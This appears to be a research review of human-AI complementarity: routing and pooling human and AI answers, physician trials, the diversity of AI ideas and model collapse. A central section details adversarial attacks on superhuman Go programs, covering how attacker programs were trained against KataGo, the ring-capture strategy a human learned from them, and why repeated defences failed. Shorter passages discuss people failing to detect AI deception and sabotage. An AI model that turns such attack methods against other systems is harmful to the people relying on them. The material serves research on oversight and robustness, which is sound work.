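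Another common measure of confidence is how many copies of the model agree, but it misses errors that every copy repeats. On the unsafe household tasks, people had the right answer to 39 questions where all five Sonnet samples gave the same wrong answer, and to 18 where all five Gemini samples did. Ties went to the AI, so even three unanimous people could not override five unanimous copies.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.4-mini to read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. Following its decisions did about as well as using the AI every time. On the datasets about deception, sabotage and unsafe robot tasks, this method and agreement between copies missed the same 59% of useful human corrections. On the other datasets, they jointly missed only 3% to 4%.

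Better signals of whether an answer is right may exist inside the models. On a set of sabotage questions, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave five identical answers 62% of the time, and agreement between its answers ranked right answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time. An estimator that the researchers trained on the model's reasoning and answers did so 67% of the time. But no routing rule built on such estimators consistently beat the better single source, and most frontier developers do not let outsiders read their models' internal activity.

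Xu and colleagues had already found that routing questions between people and an AI added little when the AI was much more accurate. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether this 0.4-point gain was real. Depending on the method, 93% to 99% of the answers came from the AI. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

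### Fact-checking with evidence but no verdict

Routing worked better in a study of fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. An AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the system 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the system's confidence.

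The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right on 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

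They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. The only kind of help that improved accuracy overall was a set of search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help.

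The combined system reached 91.3% when it used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, experienced people working without help brought the combined system to 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the help as people's skills change.

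Even in this successful case, people could not correct the AI's errors on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. These were about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, and they made up about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best combined system.

Rishub Jain led or co-led this study and the two on routing described above, so the contrast probably comes more from the tasks than from different research habits. In fact-checking, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people could look at the same kind of evidence as the AI and judge it for themselves.

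### Pooling answers by confidence

Pooling combines the human and AI answers to each question. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) turned each answer to a two-option question into a number, positive for one option and negative for the other, and further from zero the more confident the judge was. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to fit a weight for each judge, and the sign of the weighted total decided the answer.

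Pooling answers according to confidence can make a less accurate person useful, because the person may be confident when the AI is not. Suppose an AI is 70% sure of option A and a person is 90% sure of option B. If both are well calibrated, their errors are unrelated and the options were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of B are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, so the pooled answer is B with a probability of 79%. But if the AI is 99% sure of A, the odds favour A by 11 to 1, and the pooled answer is A despite the person's objection. Pooling is therefore also less likely to correct errors when the AI is confident.

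Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on 100 published neuroscience abstracts, each paired with a version whose results had been altered. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models had to pick the real one. Adding a person improved every team of models, and a person paired with a model did better than two models together. When the researchers ignored confidence and used only the answers, adding a person no longer reliably helped. They also applied the method to the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Adding a person always helped on the most distorted images, but confidence made no difference.

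The researchers deliberately used models that were only slightly better than the neuroscientists because, they explain, a person may be unable to add anything to a vastly superior teammate's work. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results show that pooling can work between judges of similar ability, but they don't show that it would work with today's best models. Zöller and colleagues' pooled medical diagnoses have the same limitation.

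### The accuracy gap

Wider research confirms that the gap in accuracy matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

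When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with one experiment that used the same interface for different tasks:

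| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign of improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis of generative AI that used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

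Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the latest models. The researchers had an agent from a different model family review a sample of the agents' work. They acknowledge that the two families may make similar errors, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

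Some recent combinations have still succeeded. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with recommendations from a language model, which had received recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the language model with the algorithm or people with the algorithm, whichever did better. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations also tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is only a correlation, and dividing the work does not necessarily give anyone an independent check on it.

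Human judgment can become less useful as the gap between human and AI ability widens, as it did in chess. After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines to examine the right positions in depth. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than people that a player who overrules one in an ordinary game is usually making a mistake.

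The routing formula suggests why a similar change could happen elsewhere. Sonnet was wrong on 35% of the safety questions, so a warning sign had to raise the odds of an error by only about a fifth before it was worth switching to people. If a model is wrong on 5% of questions and people's accuracy on its right and wrong answers stays the same, a warning sign would have to raise the odds about twelvefold. People could still correct more than a third of such a model's errors, but finding those errors would be much harder.

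### Who answers first

Trials with doctors show that giving them an AI that outperforms them does not guarantee better decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Expert graders scored their reasoning, possible diagnoses and proposed next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

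The physicians could have improved greatly by copying GPT-4's answers, but they evidently did not. They may have prompted it poorly or dismissed suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

In a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) varied whether 70 physicians got an AI's opinion before or after giving their own answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with the physician's and comment on both. Physicians who started with the AI's opinion scored 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers. The difference between the two groups' scores could be chance, although starting with the AI led to significantly better final diagnoses and next steps. Neither group outscored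 the AI alone, which scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures).

GPT-4 is now obsolete, and the trial was about improving physicians' scores. If the AI is usually right, people can raise their scores by agreeing with it more often, even if they stop correcting its errors. An organisation that wants an independent check has a different reason to ask people first, which is to record what they think before the AI can influence them. It can then route or pool those answers, or investigate the disagreements.

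The physician's opinion can also influence the AI's. When physicians answered first, they pasted their assessments into the AI along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. To keep the two opinions independent, an organisation would have to prevent the physician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both had finished.

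### Whether anyone can check an objection

People can learn when to overrule an AI if they find out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions without practice or feedback.

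When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the human-AI combination tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone, by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, it fell short by 0.31. The positive estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the experiments varied feedback alone. This pattern does fit the fact-checking study, where an AI's reasoning misled people who had no way of knowing that its verdict was wrong.

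Xu and colleagues found that AI suggestions were most useful when they made checking easier, for example by giving a person one hypothesis to test against a long text. On tedious questions, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion to avoid doing the work.

Even imperfect checking can be worthwhile. Suppose someone investigated every safety question on which people disagreed with Sonnet, and upheld 80% of people's correct objections and 20% of their mistaken ones. Accuracy would rise from 65.3% to about 72.4%, a gain several times larger than that from the best routing rule.

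Such a check is easiest to imagine for factual claims, where the investigator can read the source, and harder for deception. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split deception questions into subtasks, the subtasks were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This help did not improve people's accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having Gemini state the purpose of the whole task and explain how each subtask served it. On their main set of deception questions, people scored 48.0% with this help and 46.9% without it.

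## A shared weakness in superhuman Go programs

Routing and pooling both work poorly when an AI is confidently wrong. Programs that play the board game Go are an extreme example. They beat the best professionals, but in one kind of position they rate a win as almost certain when a person who had played for a few months might see that they are about to lose.

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Training adjusts the network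 to match the moves the search ranked highest and the results of the games.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. This attacker started from a random network and learned much as KataGo had, except that its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The attacker trained only on its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the researchers moved it to stronger versions and then let KataGo search further.

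The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked premature passing and trained another attacker. With the block removed and KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any person, the new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers estimated that training it took 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

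The attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It wins by building a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. In one game the researchers analysed, the attacker began its small group on move 20 and started to surround the ring on move 74. Simple moves would have saved the ring at any time before move 189. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

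A rule that sent KataGo's least confident moves to a person would therefore have missed the error until it was too late. KataGo lost all 1,000 test games it played without search, so a vote among copies would almost certainly have lost too.

More search helped in some positions but not in others. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier attacker and found the last position in each game from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in eight of these positions when it examined 500,000 positions instead of 1,600. But in five positions from games it had lost while examining a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

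### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that Pelrine was about a 6 dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

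Pelrine had learned a general plan: build the inner group, let the program surround it, surround the ring, and make the capture certain before the program defends. The plan did not depend on an exact sequence of moves, so people could adapt it to other opponents.

### Why self-play left the gap

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggests that the network passes information along a group's stones but cannot detect when that information has gone all the way around a ring. It would then count the same empty points several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of a single stone to break a ring could greatly shift KataGo's evaluation, even when the change barely affected the real state of the game.

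Self-play may have failed to correct the error because such rings are rare in normal games, and a copy of KataGo that also evaluates a ring as safe is unlikely to attack it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. They trained two Go programs from scratch and found that the programs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger.

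Some early versions of KataGo lost less often to certain attacks, apparently because they played so many unnecessary defensive moves that some happened to save the threatened group. Human beginners also play many such moves. A weaker judge can therefore avoid a stronger judge's error without understanding it, and may lose that advantage as its skill improves.

### Do separately trained programs share it?

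Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without retraining, on two superhuman programs from other developers. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and it often predicted wrongly, so these low win rates are weak evidence that the programs have mostly different weaknesses.

People had more success because they could adapt. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it examined up to 100,000 positions per move, and other players used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The attacker's low win rates therefore understated how widely the programs shared the weakness. A test of whether two AI systems fail on exactly the same inputs could also understate how much they share a weakness.

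These programs had different developers, but they probably all used convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small neighbouring areas. To test whether that design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of the best human players.

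The new program had the same weakness. On an 11-by-11 board where Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of victory. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. An attacker they retrained against it won 78% of full-size games, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause. The researchers suspect that self-play contributes, but the new program also reused KataGo's input features and output layers, and a much deeper network might behave differently. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the strategic dynamics of Go could also play a part.

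Like early versions of KataGo, the new program also mishandled a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. KataGo's developers had fixed the problem by manually adding positions to its training, but Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions. Ryan Li, a professional player, gained a large advantage from the opening and beat the new program. Li then agreed to avoid the opening in a second game and lost.

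These results weaken the case for replacing a human check with a model of another lineage, because programs with different developers, training games and network designs failed in the same way. But programs do not share every weakness equally. Another attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won no games against an older version or the vision transformer, even when they examined only four positions per move. However, Wu found that older versions also misjudged the positions this attacker produced, so the attacker's failure may partly reflect how specialised its attack was.

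### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also put an older version through nine rounds of defence, each time training it against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the result. Newly trained attackers all still won by capturing rings, and the table shows how well they did.

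| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers, but it remained vulnerable to rings of a slightly different size, position or inner shape. These differences are minor to a person. Tseng and colleagues say someone who knows how to beat one version of the attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

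The repairs did make the method harder for a person to use. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the new attacks against the December 2023 version of KataGo, even though that version examined only 512 positions per move. Another attack worked on the third attempt when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Pelrine could reproduce the two-stone attack only when KataGo played without search.

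A different network design may also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional layers with a transformer reduced the original attacker's average success rate from about 70% to 24%, but leaves other attacks to future work. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger KataGo networks that appeared from May 2024 onward, so current versions may be harder to beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to find such failures automatically, without training an attacker.

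### Who found the error

The strongest evidence for human judgment is that people could understand the error and generalise from it. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if an all-knowing observer could not consistently improve its results by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. None of the programs met that standard, because an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time.

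But the definition assumes that someone already knows which decisions to hand over to a person. An amateur who overruled KataGo at every disagreement would lose many games that KataGo would have won. The case meets the first two conditions for a useful human check, because people make different errors from KataGo's and are accurate enough on these positions. It does not meet the third, because neither KataGo's confidence nor agreement among its copies would show when to trust the person.

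People also did not find the ring attack themselves. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before their attacker did. The attacker learned the method from about a million games, and Pelrine learned it from the attacker. The attacker used the same kind of network and training as KataGo, so it was useful because it had a different opponent and goal rather than a different way of thinking. Training a similar system to look for errors might therefore give a developer some of the independence that people offer.

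Still, people played an important part in the discovery. The project began after Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, hand-built a position that KataGo played badly. Black could always win by connecting its groups whenever White threatened to divide them, but KataGo lost as Black 40% of the time in games against itself. The position was unlike anything in a normal game, but it showed that a person could find a weakness in KataGo without an attacking program. People also decided to block the passing trick and keep looking.

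### Beyond games with clear rules

Every game of Go has a clear winner under the rules, so an attacking program can learn from a million games. Hospitals and governments rarely get such quick and certain feedback, so attacking programs may be harder to train in those settings. People could then have to do more of the searching for errors, although their objections would also be harder to confirm.

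The case also provides little evidence about how often people could correct ordinary mistakes. Rings rarely appear unless someone creates them on purpose, and KataGo remains far stronger than any person in normal play. The result is more relevant when someone tries to make an AI system fail, as in fraud or a cyberattack, because an opponent who finds one shared weakness can use it against every copy.

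Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be easier to defend than other domains, because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and the programs are far better than people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games, which may be why it could miss something so obvious to people. Language models learn from human writing, so people may be less likely to notice the errors that those models share.

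## Studies of how varied human and AI ideas are

KataGo may have kept its blind spot because copies of the program rarely tried the attack that would have exposed it. Language models could have a similar problem if thousands of copies keep suggesting the same few ideas.

### Originality and variety

Suppose ten people and ten copies of an AI each suggest a new use for a brick. All ten copies suggest grinding it into pigment, and judges rate this idea 8 out of 10 for originality. The people suggest ten different uses, which score 5 on average. The AI's idea is more original, but it is the only one the copies produced. Since an eleventh copy would just repeat it, asking another person is the better way to look for a new idea.

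Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found a milder version of this pattern when they gave 22 language models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. In one test, the models and people listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork or trousers. In another, they began with a given word and produced a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they listed ten words that were as unrelated as possible.

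The researchers scored the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text's meaning. The distance between two embeddings is near 0 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and near 1 if they are unrelated. The originality score measures how far a respondent's answers were from the prompt or from each other. To measure variety, the researchers combined each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text and calculated its distance from every other respondent's text. To keep closely related models from distorting the comparison with people, they used only seven models, each from a different developer.

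| Test | AI originality | Human originality | AI variety | Human variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two tests and slightly less on the other, but their answers were less varied on all three. Differences in writing style explain only part of the gap. Among one-word uses alone, the models scored 0.708 for variety and people 0.850. Telling the models to be bold and original and promising $200 for the top score raised their variety on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human level.

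Using models from different developers barely increased the variety of answers. On a longer list of objects, five Llama models scored 0.441 for variety and the seven unrelated models scored 0.445. People who took the tests in person before chatbots were common gave answers about as varied as the online participants' answers, so AI-written answers probably did not distort the human results much.

These scores do not show that the human ideas were useful. Both the originality and variety scores increase with distance in meaning, so a nonsensical idea, such as using a fork as "Tuesday", would score well on both. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

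### How alike models' answers are

The creativity tests are artificial, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had actually made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity as 1 minus the distance between embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

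For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues say this range only gives a sense of scale, because two answers to the same request will be alike in topic and format even if they contain different ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same request. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, they picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The shared request therefore explains much of the similarity, but not all of it, since answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often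 as these pairs did.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The share was 90.2% in the original study's answers. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither study measured how often people would choose the river, an ancient metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online pilot. They suspected that language models had written most of the responses, so they discarded them.

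### Shared meaning in different words

Embeddings also miss many differences that readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how alike 90 pairs of answers were. The similarity of whole-answer embeddings correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings for meaning, and hardly at all with their ratings for form, such as length and use of lists. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

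The researchers then compared 18 models on 25 features, using at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests. For each feature, they calculated

*N* = (*D*_random − *D*_between) / (*D*_random − *D*_within)

where *D*_within is the average distance between answers from one model to the same request, *D*_between is the distance between answers from different models to the same request, and *D*_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all models and requests. If *N* is 1, another model's answer is no more different than a second answer from the same model. If *N* is 0, it is as different as a random answer.

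| Feature | *N* |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | 0.91 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Shared phrases | 0.34 |
| Opening lines | 0.12 |
| Closing lines | 0.10 |

Models therefore say similar things in different words. Earlier studies that relied on embeddings overstated how alike whole answers are. But someone who wants new ideas cares more about meaning than opening lines, and the models' answers are still similar in meaning even on the better measure.

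The 0.91 overstates the closeness, though, because the random answers are mostly about other topics. The distance was 0.895 for random answers, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from one model. If *D*_random were 0.29, about the distance between different ideas for the same request in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, *N* would be about 0.6. This is only a rough guide because the two studies used different embedding programs, but it suggests that mixing models adds more variety than the 0.91 implies.

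Whether models are growing more alike also depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues relied on embeddings alone and treated each list of uses as one text, so changes in length or format could explain some of the fall.

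Qiu and colleagues found a similar decline among 15 open-weight models from five families. The distance between models, measured with embeddings, fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but it rose by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence. Each model's own answers became more alike on most features. That trend is more worrying for a population of copies, because the copies all come from one model.

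### Why training narrows output

AI answers lack variety partly because developers often tune models on human ratings, and people prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research by Zhang and others in which raters tended to favour answers the untuned model was already more likely to give, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

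A short calculation shows how a mild preference of this kind can shrink the range of ideas. In the standard mathematical description of preference tuning, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(reward/β), where β controls how close the tuned model stays to the original. Suppose that raters reward typical answers by α times the logarithm of their old probability. Among answers of equal quality, the new probability is then proportional to

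(old probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. Three equally good ideas that began at 60%, 30% and 10% would end at 78%, 20% and 2%. In this case, human judgment makes the AI less varied, and collecting more ratings would not help because the bias is in the raters' preferences.

Training before preference tuning can also reduce variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each stage of training for several versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. One version lost 62% of its variety in meaning while learning from worked answers written by two other AI models, and preference tuning then removed only another 4%. Another version, which also learned from a broader set of sources, lost 38% before preference tuning and 23% during it. A third kind skipped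 both stages, learned only by trial and error on tasks such as maths and code, and kept 93%.

The loss of variety came with better stories. Stories from the two fully trained versions beat those from the pretrained model (before any of this tuning) more than 97% of the time, but were 63% less varied. The versions trained only by trial and error kept nearly all of the variety in stories but beat the pretrained model only about half the time. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

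The preference for certain ideas may start even earlier. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked a pretrained Llama model to complete the sentence "Time is…". Its answers varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request to imitate a chatbot, 87% of the answers compared time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach the model new ideas. Adding one example that compared time to a river made that answer more common, but an example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect until they had repeated it about five to seven times in the training data. They conclude that later training reveals and strengthens preferences that the model picked up from its original training text. Their experiments covered five topics and used small models.

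But some habits come from later training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock tale about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that overlapping training data and similar tuning could also give models from different developers the same habits.

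### Model collapse

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, rare ideas could disappear. Researchers call this and several related problems *model collapse*. Suppose an idea appears in one of every thousand texts a model writes, and a new model learns only from a thousand of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idea. If none does, and each later model learns only from its predecessor, the idea is permanently lost.

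The danger is much smaller if developers keep the original human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not keep getting worse when AI text accumulated alongside human text instead of replacing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixing in real data does not prevent collapse unless the share of AI-generated data shrinks towards zero.

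These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define "model collapse" differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under a strict one, a model has collapsed if training on AI data makes it any worse than training on real data alone would have. Under another, collapse means errors grow without limit from one model to the next. Training on a mixture of human and AI text can therefore cause collapse under the first definition while preventing it under the second.

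Schaeffer and colleagues expect developers to avoid the catastrophic forms of model collapse, because developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model. They still expect some rare data to be lost, but do not know how much or how quickly. According to work cited in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), small languages and marginalised groups could suffer first because models have fewer examples of them.

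This is a good reason to preserve human writing but a weaker one to keep consulting people, because leading developers already have large archives of text from before chatbots. New human writing would help only if it contained something the archives lack, and it would help less if people's writing became more like AI's.

### When variety is worth having

A varied set of ideas is useful only if someone can find the good ones in it. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. People's ideas have an average quality of 50 and an AI's have an average of 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. On any one question, the quality of two people's ideas correlates at 0.3 and that of two copies' ideas at 0.9. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of *n* ideas is

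average + 10 × √(1 − ρ) × *m*(*n*)

where ρ is the correlation and *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. A perfect judge always finds the best idea. A weak judge, whose scores correlate at 0.3 with the true quality of the ideas on offer, gets only 30% of the gain over the average.

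| Number of ideas | People, perfect judge | AI copies, perfect judge | People, weak judge | AI copies, weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 63 | 65 | 54 | 61 |
| 100 | 71 | 68 | 56 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 70 | 58 | 63 |

A hundred people produce a better idea than a thousand AI copies if a perfect judge makes the selection. The copies do better at every group size shown when the judge is weak, because variety then adds little and their ideas are better on average.

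Adding people can also help when their best idea would usually be worse than the AI copies' best. If the quality of human and AI ideas is unrelated, adding ten people to the thousand copies raises the expected best idea from about 70 to 72, roughly as much as adding 9,000 more copies would. One of the ten would have the best idea on about a quarter of questions. Again, this gain requires a judge who can recognise the best idea.

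AI may not be a reliable judge of such ideas. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with scores from AI judges and from the reward models that developers use in training. The scores matched the human ratings less closely for answers of similar quality, and for answers that people disagreed about. Some of this drop was inevitable, because answers that differ only slightly are harder for any judge to rank. But people are likely to disagree about an unusual idea, so the result suggests that an AI judge could miss ideas that some people would value.

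Mathematics is different because people and computers can check a proof. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. However similar AI answers usually are, AI found something that generations of people with varied ideas had not. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only repeat human ideas.

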